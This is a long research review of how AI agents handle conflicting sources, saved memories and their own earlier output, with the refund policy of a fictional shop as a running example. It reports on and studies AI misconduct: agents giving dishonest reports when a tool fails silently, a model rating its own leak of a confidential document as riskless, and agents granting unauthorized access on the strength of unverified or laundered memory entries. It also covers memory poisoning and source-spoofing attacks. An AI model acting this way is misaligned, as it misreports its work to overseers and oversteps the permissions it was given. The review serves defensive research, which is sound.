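A search may also return two documents that contradict each other on a subject the model knows nothing about. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, created 7,440 such conflicts about fictional people, places and products, each a pair of tables that differ in one value, such as a person's date of birth. Thirteen open-weight models had to choose between the two values, with each pair of tables presented in both orders.

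The researchers first measured the probability that a model chose value A when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured it again:

source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model had for the value itself. All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, government sources ranked first, followed by newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to either of the other two. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

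This is a sensible rule of thumb, but repetition easily defeats it. Schuster and colleagues gave models the government's table once and a social media user's table twice. The second copy added no evidence, yet all the models now preferred the social media value, with an average shift of 30 points. Identical tables from two different users shifted the preference by 34 points, but a single table naming both users as its sources shifted it by only 6. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

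The same situation could arise without an attacker. If the shop has copied its outdated refund policy into five help pages and the current policy into one, a search may return several copies of the old policy. Removing duplicates before the model sees them would help, but copies are rarely word for word, so exact matching would miss many of them.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition, which weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. They trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed table, this reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6. The study used forced choices without step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason first may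 behave differently.

### Asking the model to check

Telling a model to check a passage before answering can backfire, as Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench*. They paired 3,629 questions about dated news events with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. Their baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct. The "Verify" prompt told it to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows results, in percent, for events from before the models' training ended.

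| Model | Believed false passage: baseline | Believed false passage: Verify | Correct with true passage: baseline | Correct with true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

The Verify prompt made GPT-5.1 believe more false passages and abstain on many true ones, probably because it gave the passage priority over the model's knowledge. On 902 questions about later events, giving the passage priority without any check also made models believe more falsehoods, and the Verify prompt did somewhat better. A model that may not rely on what it knows has little basis for checking a passage, because a fluent false passage looks much like a true one.

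Another prompt warned that passages might mislead and told the model to rely first on what it had learned in training. It restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers lost under Verify, and accuracy on true passages barely changed. But this works only when the model has learned the answer. Without passages, the models could answer at most 10% of questions about events after their training ended, and under the baseline prompt they accepted false passages about those events 72–94% of the time. The same limit applies to the shop's refund policy, which no model learned in training.

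Varlamov and colleagues also found that warnings have drawbacks. When told that the tool might be unreliable, Llama-3.1-8B kept 13 percentage points more of its correct answers, but it followed correct tool results 7 points less often and was 61 points less likely to abstain when the tool returned an error. A prompt that let it withhold an answer and report the disagreement cut its use of correct results from 88% to 24%. Fine-tuning improved two of the four models without a detectable loss of this kind, but failed on the other two.

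### Cues that track reliability

A writer can easily add the word "verified", the name of a ministry or a second copy of a paragraph. Cues that the writer doesn't control are more useful. For example, a web address that the harness recorded while fetching a page is better evidence of the page's source than the same address typed into the page, which is only the writer's claim.

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested whether models can judge a website's standing from its domain name. They compared the models' scores for 10,000 domains with PageRank, a measure of importance based on links from other sites. The best model's ranking correlated with PageRank at 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding page text usually made models worse at comparing a list of sites, but it helped them compare pairs of similar standing.

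They then gave five models 120 yes-or-no questions, each with ten web pages from sources of mixed standing. Accuracy was 51–58% when the models received all the pages. When each model first scored the pages by web address alone and kept only the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose to 63–77%. Keeping only the most relevant page lowered accuracy in four of the five models.

The models therefore have some knowledge of which sources to trust, and a separate step that hides the text can reveal it. But PageRank measures prominence, and a specialist's blog may be more accurate than a famous site. PageRank also doesn't help with a shop's internal files, where the useful facts are who approved a policy and whether a newer version exists.

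A tool's status field can indicate whether its output is reliable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) ran 1,024 tests in which a tool never returned a usable value. Agents never misreported the result when the status was "error", but they gave dishonest reports 45.3% of the time when the status was "ok" and the value was stale, corrupted, cut off or otherwise unusable. An accurate status field is clearly valuable, but it depends on the tool detecting its own failure, and a search tool that returns an outdated policy has worked normally, so it has no failure to detect.

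The most reliable cue is an independent check. Before the three main studies, Bronder ran 144 conversations in which Claude Opus 5 could look up the code with a second tool that was always correct. The model used the tool in every conversation and always gave the right code, including in the 96 conversations with a wrong code planted in them. The prompts differed from those in the later studies, so the tool alone may not explain the improvement. Real checks may also be slow, expensive or wrong.

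A check is useful only if it covers the claim in question. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where the evidence contained a physical impossibility and none of eleven models noticed. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that didn't test for the impossibility, then concluded that the timestamps had been verified. Similarly, a tool that confirms refund-policy.pdf is a genuine company file doesn't show that its policy is still in force.

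## Does a model judge text differently when it seems to be its own?

A saved note usually comes from the model itself, and a model may check text less carefully when it looks like the model's own past output than when the same text looks like someone else's. If so, the shop's assistant would be more likely to catch the false refund policy in a quoted document than in a note it had saved.

Models judge their own work more leniently in some settings, occasionally by a wide margin. But the best evidence comes from text that a model has just written and that is still in an assistant message, and saved notes are rarely presented to a model that way.

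### The same patch in two places

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the input implies that the model took it.

In the main coding test, a model wrote a patch (a proposed code change) for a real software problem and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it stayed in the model's last assistant message and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

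When GPT-5 rated its own patches in the baseline format, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a working patch scored higher than a failing one in about 99 of 100 pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Most of the drop came from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches. GPT-5 wrote the patches in all three formats, so a preference for its own style can't explain the drop.

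Some other shifts were larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when it had written the code itself after following a planted instruction. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself earlier. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason had no consistent effect.

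Putting code in an assistant message was usually not enough to bias a model's review of it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in formats that implied Claude had written them, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. Across pairs of models, ratings rose mainly when the rater was also the author. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own answers, but they don't identify the mechanism.

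The pattern was less consistent outside coding. Ratings also shifted in 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, which the models had not generated. On ready-made ethics essays, the average rating became more lenient for three of the ten models and harsher for the other seven.

### When the prompt names the author

Placing a patch in an assistant message implies that the model wrote it. A prompt can also state the author explicitly, with words such as "you wrote this". Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user message and changed only whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these versions.

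*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers had ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, then rate the sets on a seven-point scale. Because every set drew on the same sentences, the judges couldn't recognize their own selections by writing style. Sets labeled "your own selection" scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher than sets labeled "another language model", regardless of which model had actually chosen them. The difference was in the same direction for all ten judges. Without labels, the judges showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for set quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

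The two results are similar relative to their scales. The average gap that Chae and colleagues found was about 7% of the length of their scale, and half a point is about 5% of the scale for patches. An explicit label seems to have a small effect on ratings, much smaller than the effect of a model's own previous turn. The label could still decide a close case, especially on a question of taste that no test can settle.

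Authorship mattered more in an experiment on whether models change their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a second, fictitious model and let it answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence, even though it added no new information about the city.

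The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma also wasn't simply copying what it saw, since on an easy task where the researchers had swapped its correct answer for a wrong one, it abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

A statement about authorship barely changed the ratings of code but removed Gemma's tendency to stick with its answer. One possible reason is that denying authorship can cancel the impression, already created by the conversation, that the model wrote the text, while claiming authorship of text in a user message creates only a weak impression. Neither study tested this explanation, and the tasks and models also differed.

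### The self-correction blind spot

A model can also fail to fix an error in its own text that it would fix in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the model's own turn or in the user's message. In one example, the error was answering 3 to "What is 1 + 1?" The model stopped without correcting the error when it was in the model's own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message.

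The self-correction blind spot measures this difference:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A score of 0% means that the model corrects errors equally often whether they appear in its own turn or the user's, and a score of 100% means that it never corrects errors in its own turn. Fourteen open models without extended reasoning averaged 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. The models could correct many of the same errors when a user appeared to have made them, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

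The models had not made these errors themselves, whereas in the code reviews ratings rose mainly for a model's own patches. However, the two conditions also call for different behavior. In its own turn, the model is partway through a reply that already contains an answer and can stop there, but after a user's message it has to write something. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from position in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship.

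Training seems to explain much of the blind spot. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none of the words, such as "Wait" or "However", that often introduce a correction. In two large sets of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) still calls it an open theoretical question why generating a token makes a model worse at detecting an error in it.

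Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without training. Tsui also computed a direction from the average difference in activations between the two conditions. Subtracting a multiple of this direction at one layer made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more errors in their own turn. A direction computed from one set of math problems also worked on others, though Qwen's blind spot on the easiest set was too small to show a clear effect. This is good evidence that the model's internal representation of role affects whether it corrects itself. But "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work another way.

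Planted errors don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, so Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, no matter whose errors they seemed to be.

### Leniency and reliance

These experiments mostly measure leniency, meaning how readily a model overlooks faults in text it is supposed to assess. An agent with a saved note usually has some other task to do, and it may rely on the note as evidence without ever assessing it. A model can be lenient toward a text it would never rely on, and it can also rely on a text whose faults it would have noticed if asked to check.

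The distinction helps make sense of a result that seems to contradict the hypothesis. In the color-code task, Claude Opus 5 never adopted a wrong code from an earlier assistant statement. It also never used the code in 12 trials Bronder ran where the assistant's statement was correct, although the system prompt told it to treat assistant statements as available context. The model abstained regardless of what the statements claimed, rather than examining them and rejecting the false ones, so these results don't show how harshly it would have judged them.

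Gemma, by contrast, relied on its earlier answer. That answer came from Gemma's own attempt at the question, whereas the color code was arbitrary and the model could abstain. A model may give its past output more weight when that output looks like the result of work on the same problem.

Agents can also treat a record of their own actions as evidence. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) added an agent's log lines to its history over three rounds, then had a model write memory entries from that history. The model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 when neutral text replaced the log. In nearly all the failures that came from the log, the model mistook an escalation, a refusal or an order for permission.

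At the shop, the agent might log that it had passed a $620 refund request to a manager, and that entry could come back as a note saying the manager had approved it. But in the experiment, unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points. The neutral text also differed from the log in content, so the comparison doesn't show that a model would have trusted the same lines less if another agent had written them.

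### From own output to own memory

Models go easier on their own output, but this bias depends on how the output reaches them. It may therefore not extend to memory entries, even though these are also a model's own output, because Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI don't deliver saved notes as assistant messages.

The baseline in the code reviews resembles a saved note more closely than the assistant-turn formats do. In the baseline, GPT-5 saw its own patch in a user message at the start of a new conversation and told good patches from bad ones almost perfectly. Moving a conclusion out of the assistant's turn may therefore make a model better at checking it. Tsui makes a similar suggestion for multi-agent systems, where one agent could receive another's output as outside input.

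This is only partly reassuring. GPT-5 checked its patches because the researchers asked it to, and a harness that loads memory normally includes no such instruction. Style may also still have an effect when text is placed elsewhere, since a model can take forged reasoning for its own even in a user message or tool result. Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions or compaction, in which a harness shortens an earlier conversation to save space.

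A model may not recognize an old note as its own. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models word pairs in which either the researchers or the model supplied the second word. When asked immediately, the models always identified the words they had produced. When asked after a block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the researchers' words, where guessing would score 50%. A longer note might be easier to recognize, since a single word offers few clues to its author. But after several sessions, a heading such as "Your memory" may be a model's main evidence of who wrote the note.

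Some deference to such a note would also be sensible. The earlier session may have read a contract or spoken to a manager, and the current session has no access to either. But the model can't tell from the heading whether the note is based on such evidence or on a customer's remark.

### Tests of first-person memory wording

A direct test would keep a note's content, role and position the same and change only whether the input attributes it to the model or to someone else. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

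*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) presented an answer either as the model's own conclusion or as something an earlier note had recorded and nobody had verified. These framings differ in confidence as well as authorship, so either could explain a difference in behavior. The models' behavior changed reliably only with an added instruction about what to do.

*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) kept the selected memories fixed and changed their section labels and organization. One of nine comparisons across four tasks showed a difference, with accuracy rising from 73.7% to 77.7%, but it was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The way a harness arranges memory may therefore matter little, though the study did not test first-person wording.

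In their tests of instruction conflicts, Laddha and colleagues always labeled the memory line as the model's own note and never credited the same line to another writer. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) likewise put all saved material in a user message headed "Your memory". Under that heading, it compared raw transcripts with notes the model had written from the same sessions, and the notes usually changed later behavior more. Because the heading was the same for both, the difference must come from what the model kept, dropped or reworded when it wrote the notes.

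## What is lost when a document or remark becomes a memory?

When a model turns a conversation into memory entries, it tends to keep a claim but drop what a reader would need to judge it, such as who made it, how sure they were, when they made it and when it applies.

Agents often act on the shortened version as if it were established fact. Naming the speaker in the text of the note helps only a little. A stored label has worked much better in tests where the agent also had a rule about what each label permits.

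### From a conversation to a memory entry

In a typical system, the harness asks a model to list the information worth keeping from a conversation as short statements, then adds them to the store. In many systems, a model also merges, rewrites or deletes older entries on the same subject. A later session receives the entries that match its task, usually without the conversation behind them. *HaluMem* (2025) tested memory systems separately on extracting memories, updating them and answering questions from them, and found problems at all three stages.

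Suppose a customer tells a shop's assistant, "I think someone told me last December that refunds above $500 need no approval during the holiday sale." A model that extracts short, lasting facts might save "Refunds above $500 need no approval." This entry is shorter and easier to find, but it omits the speaker (a customer repeating someone else), the hedge ("I think"), the date and the scope (one sale), so it reads like company policy.

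The model's instructions can encourage this. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, adapted the instructions of several memory products for a benchmark. The version based on Graphiti, which stores facts as a graph, includes the line "Do not append reasoning or confidence commentary to a fact." The version based on LangMem instead includes an instruction to mark uncertain or reported information as such.

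Ordinary summarizing can also lose a claim's scope. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that models tended to state findings more broadly than the original texts, although summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

### How Alice became an admin

*Manufactured Confidence* tested how two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, store a passing remark. In its main example, a user mentioned that Alice was promoted, and mem0 stored "Alice's clearance is admin." In another, a user complaining about a coffee machine mentioned that Alice "made admin last Friday." Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which refers to a different week depending on when a model reads it.

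Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact in every trial, with no sign of who had reported it. A third store, which kept each message word for word, never did. However, the test counted an entry as a plain fact if it lacked words such as "said", "noted" or "user:". This store put "user:" before every message, so its entries could not be counted as plain facts.

The planted remarks were also casual, with no hedges such as "probably", so these trials are better evidence that memories lose the speaker than that they lose doubt. A smaller test of Zep, a memory service meant to reconcile new facts with old ones, used hedged remarks about 12 people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned "rumor has it" remarks into plain facts in 11 of 12 cases.

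*Manufactured Confidence* tested how agents respond to such wording by putting different versions of the claim directly into the input of an agent that controls access to files. Alice was a viewer, the lowest of four clearance levels, but every version described her as an admin, the second highest. The table gives the percentage of requests that the agent granted without authorization.

| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
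|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests. In a separate check on three models, agents given the plain statement granted every request within an admin's permissions and refused only those reserved for owners.

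Confident wording led to unauthorized access whatever source the claim named, while most hedges sharply reduced it. The exception was "reportedly", which four of the five models treated like a plain statement. In 18 of 19 such cases, Claude Sonnet granted access even though its explanation acknowledged the weak evidence. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama granted access, they never treated the word as a sign of doubt in their explanations, though at least one explanation repeated it.

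Agents here already accepted the plain statement completely, so attributing it to a more authoritative source could not increase acceptance. This result therefore need not conflict with the evidence that "according to the verified source" makes a false trivia answer far more persuasive. It does show that attributing a claim to an ordinary user rarely makes an agent more careful.

### Tags, warnings and a second source

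*Manufactured Confidence* then tested several remedies. Adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's confident entries reduced unauthorized grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. When the memory was correct, the same kind of tag led Claude Haiku to refer 74% of requests to a person needlessly, while Qwen ignored the tag and referred none.

The agents stopped making unauthorized grants when a stronger instruction described the memory as unreliable and required them to escalate any decision that depended on it. But they then escalated every request, including those where the memory was correct. They had stopped using memory and were no better at telling good entries from bad ones.

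Giving the agent a second source worked much better. With access to a staff directory, all three tested models made the correct decision every time, whether the memory was right or wrong. Both the directory and the second tool that Claude Opus 5 used to check color codes were always correct, so neither experiment shows what happens when two imperfect sources disagree.

Telling the model to keep hedges and attributions during consolidation also helped. Wrong grants based on hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and agents could still act on remarks that had been confident from the start. Word-for-word storage offered less protection than its perfect score suggests. Without a tag, four of the five models granted just as many unauthorized requests from the original message as from mem0's entry, and only Claude Sonnet escalated them.

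These tests used small sets of constructed scenarios, often 4 to 16 per condition, and the memory was usually the only evidence of Alice's clearance, so the percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents make such mistakes.

### The same claim from a different speaker

A person can make a true claim without having the authority to settle the matter. Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench to test whether consolidation preserves the distinction between a claim's truth and the speaker's authority. It contains 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In each pair, different speakers make the same claim.

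In one pair, a user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, the tool result adds that a third-party report lists the user's home city as Asterhaven. In the second, the user states this directly. A later request requires the home city but doesn't give it, and the agent may fill it in from memory only if the user supplied it.

Zhan and colleagues tested seven consolidation instructions on each of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They counted an "authority upgrade" when a memory entry dropped the limits set by the claim's source, for example by turning a third-party report into a fact about the user. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination had no upgrades only because it saved none of the 350 unauthorized claims.

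On average, consolidation upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorized claims, preserved the source of 8.2% and left out the other 74.0%. About two thirds of the claims that reached memory had therefore lost their source. This share depended heavily on the instructions. With instructions that forbade adding provenance information, consolidation upgraded 401 of the 419 claims it saved, or 96%. With the LangMem version, which included a request for caveats, it upgraded 393 of 831, or 47%. Both versions led to upgrades of about 16% of all claims, because about twice as many were saved with the LangMem version.

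In another test, the researchers marked the claim and told the models to save it. The upgrade rate rose to 55.8%, but an added instruction to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty cut it to 9.9%, and the models saved almost as many claims. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models. The result for GPT-5.4 mini fits that conclusion, since it upgraded 29.7% of claims even with the added instruction. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 56.3% to 0.6%, so some models can preserve a source very well when told to.

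The study ran adapted instructions in a common setup, not the memory products themselves, so these rates don't rank the products.

### What agents do without the source

To test the agent's behavior separately from consolidation, Zhan and colleagues also wrote memory entries themselves and gave them to the seven models. They counted an action as unauthorized if it used a claim that the claim's source couldn't authorize. They counted the same action as a completed task if the user had made the claim. The table shows average percentages.

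| Memory given to the agent | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Claim with its source in the text | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Claim without its source, plus a correct label and rule | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Claim with its source in the text, plus a correct label and rule | 2.7 | 53.9 |

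The two figures in the first row had to be similar because, without its source, the entry is the same sentence in both versions, and an agent can't distinguish them. The 50.3% mainly measures how often models act on a memory that fits the request.

The labels were "Authorized" for claims from the user, "Attested" for claims from the assistant and "Unendorsed" for claims from tools. The prompt also explained what each label allowed. For example, an agent needed the user's confirmation before using an unendorsed claim to fill in a protected detail of an action.

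The researchers then tested whether software could produce these labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memory entries, and Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that each entry came from. Ordinary code converted that message's role into a label, and the system stored the label with the entry. When Gemini later acted on these memories, the labels reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9% to 0%, while task success barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. On the 70 pairs held out of the design process, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to 0. Those pairs came from only ten base conversations, so the true rate could still be above zero.

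During consolidation, the system saved only 256 of the 350 claims that users had made themselves. Labels can't restore the missing claims, which helps explain why task success was low with or without labels.

This scheme labels everything from the user as "Authorized". At the shop, the user is the customer, so a customer's claim that large refunds need no approval would receive the strongest label. To use the scheme, the shop would need labels that depend on the subject, so that a customer could change their own delivery address but not the refund policy.

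### Why a label can work when a note in the text does not

The two studies have several findings in common, though they seem to differ on whether recording a source helps. Attribution to a user made little difference to most agents in *Manufactured Confidence*, whereas labels nearly eliminated unauthorized actions in AuthMem-Bench. But naming the source in the text lowered unauthorized actions in AuthMem-Bench by only about 10 points. A general warning there suppressed correct and incorrect actions equally, much as the instruction to distrust memory had done in *Manufactured Confidence*.

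A label can have more effect because it varies from entry to entry and comes with a rule. An agent that reads "a user states that Alice is an admin" still has to decide whether a user's word is enough, and most of the models decided it was. An "unverified" tag also leaves that decision to the agent. The instruction to distrust memory included a rule, but the rule applied to good and bad entries alike, as did Bronder's "unchecked" wrapper.

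This explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither study tested the same labels with and without the rule, and the studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Some models may not follow such a rule reliably. GPT-5.4 mini still took unauthorized actions in 33.1% of cases when the entry had a correct label but no source in its text.

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach to answering questions. Its system stores the original evidence, the terms used to find it and the claims it supports as separate items, and treats only supported claims as facts. It outperformed other memory systems on two benchmarks, especially on questions that required tracking sources.

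### Genuine experiences, wrong lessons

Agents also save lessons about how to do a job, and a lesson can be wrong even when every experience behind it is genuine. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenarios such as a support desk that handles duplicate tickets. Merging two tickets works well when the account and order numbers match. A model that sees mostly successful merges may save the lesson "merge similar tickets" without that condition, and then merge two different customers' tickets.

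Pan and colleagues studied several ways to corrupt memory formation, including fabricating records. Three of these methods use only records that are genuine within the scenario. The researchers changed the mix of situations in which an action had succeeded, chose which records to keep from a fixed pool, or changed the order in which the model processed the same records. The next table shows how often two models still took the correct action, in percent.

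| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading mix of situations: new case within the lesson's proper scope | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Misleading mix of situations: new case outside that scope | 26.7 | 52.0 |
| Memory formed from all the records | 96.2 | 93.7 |
| Memory formed from a misleading selection | 28.8 | 47.6 |
| Same records in random order | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Same records in a misleading order | 42.1 | 62.4 |

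The lessons worked almost perfectly where they applied but often failed elsewhere, so a developer who tested only familiar cases would miss the failures. Across the six models studied, a misleading order caused the wrong action in 37% to 95% of multiple-choice questions.

Those rates include only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with memory formed from a fair set of records, so they don't show how often such failures happen in practice. The misleading order always ended with records that favored the wrong action, so part of its effect may come from a preference for recent examples. The effect also depended on how the system updated its memory.

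Pan and colleagues designed these conditions as attacks, but something similar could happen by chance. If the shop's assistant consolidates its notes just after a holiday sale, its most recent refunds may all have been made under looser rules.

### Repeated rewriting

A memory can also get worse as a model keeps revising it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that the model could solve without memory. The model built a memory from the correct solutions, revising it after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it consolidated all the solutions in one step, it still solved every puzzle.

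Some of the damage occurred because each revision tended to remove the conditions under which a lesson held. A procedure for one household task then interfered with a similar task that needed an extra step. The researchers also tested restrictions on what the model could do during an update, again with GPT-5.4 and puzzles of this kind.

| Update method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model may rewrite earlier entries | 43.2 |
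| Model only adds entries, but sees earlier ones | 50.0 |
| Model adds and deletes entries, but never edits them | 64.0 |
| Model only adds entries and can't see earlier ones | 70.0 |
| System keeps the raw records, with no consolidation | 76.6 |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step, but forbidding it gained only 6.8 points when the model could still see its earlier entries. Hiding those entries as well gained another 20. The model seems to carry mistakes from old entries into new ones even when it doesn't change the old ones.

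More capable models also declined. When four recent models managed their own memory over 400 steps, all improved at first and then fell 10 to 22 points from their peaks. GPT-5.5 ended at 68%, below the 78% it scored without memory, while Claude Sonnet 5 ended at 48%, still above its no-memory score of 40%. Keeping raw records is a safer default, but the records grow without limit, so an agent that works for months will eventually need to consolidate them in some way.

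### Facts that were true when the model saved them

Memories also go out of date. In another test from *Manufactured Confidence*, which involved no attacker, Alice really had been an admin but later became a viewer. When the conversation mentioned the change, both memory products recorded it and the agent made no unauthorized grants. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products kept the record of her promotion to admin, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Consolidation only partly explains these errors, since a word-for-word record would have been just as old.

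A store may also hold both the old fact and its replacement. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) collected 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete belonged to. On the 468 facts used for testing, an ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time, because a question about the athlete's current team matches both versions about equally well.

Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old version usually remained among the top five. Results below the first can still affect a model's accuracy. Two of Murshed's systems returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the results below it. When the text showed no dates, one model's accuracy differed by 29.5 points between the two systems, and the other's by 65.6.

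In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single outdated statement. They gave models four statements, one of which held the current answer, then replaced an unrelated statement with the old version of the fact. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, although the prompt explained that higher-numbered statements were newer. Every new error repeated the old value. However, the old values often matched real-world knowledge and the invented updates contradicted it, so age alone may not explain the errors.

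Dates can also mislead models. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models the current answer alongside an outdated note, and varied the note's label, date, claimed source and position. Dating the note later than the current answer increased reliance on the note by 52 to 56 points in the two larger models (4 and 8 billion parameters) and by 15 to 26 points in the two smaller ones. Removing the heading that identified it as a note added 23 to 39 points, while an official-sounding source added only 11 to 14.

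The larger models were misled because they could read the dates correctly. A memory system could cause the same error by dating an entry from when it was saved. If a customer repeats an old refund policy today, the new entry will look more recent than the current policy file.

Replacing the old entry avoids these problems, but the system must first detect that two statements concern the same fact. Murshed found that when the system matched exact names, the current version came first in 97.2% of searches if every statement used the full name, but in 16.9% if later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Graphiti instead keeps old entries and can mark them as invalid, but Murshed found that its default search ignores the mark.

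An athlete's current team has one correct value, so replacing an outdated entry removes nothing needed to answer questions about the present. The evidence that rewriting does damage comes from lessons, which may depend on conditions that a rewrite loses.

A user's remark can make a stored fact obsolete without mentioning it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the system has to infer that it should stop suggesting a bicycle for the commute. A newer date or a matching name would not help, because the user never says anything new about cycling. *STALE* tests whether models notice the change, reject questions that assume the old situation and adjust their advice without a reminder. Across 400 such conflicts, the best model succeeded 55.2% of the time.

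## Is memory harder to defend against injection than a labeled document?

Memory is harder to defend in one clear respect, because hostile text that reaches it can affect later sessions, when the defender may no longer have the original or any record of its source. But an attack through memory also takes more steps, since the agent has to save the text, load it in a later session and then act on it.

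Nobody appears to have tested the same hostile text both as a memory entry and as a labeled document. The evidence therefore shows where defenses fail on each path, but not whether a model is more likely to follow text because it comes from memory.

### Two paths for one email

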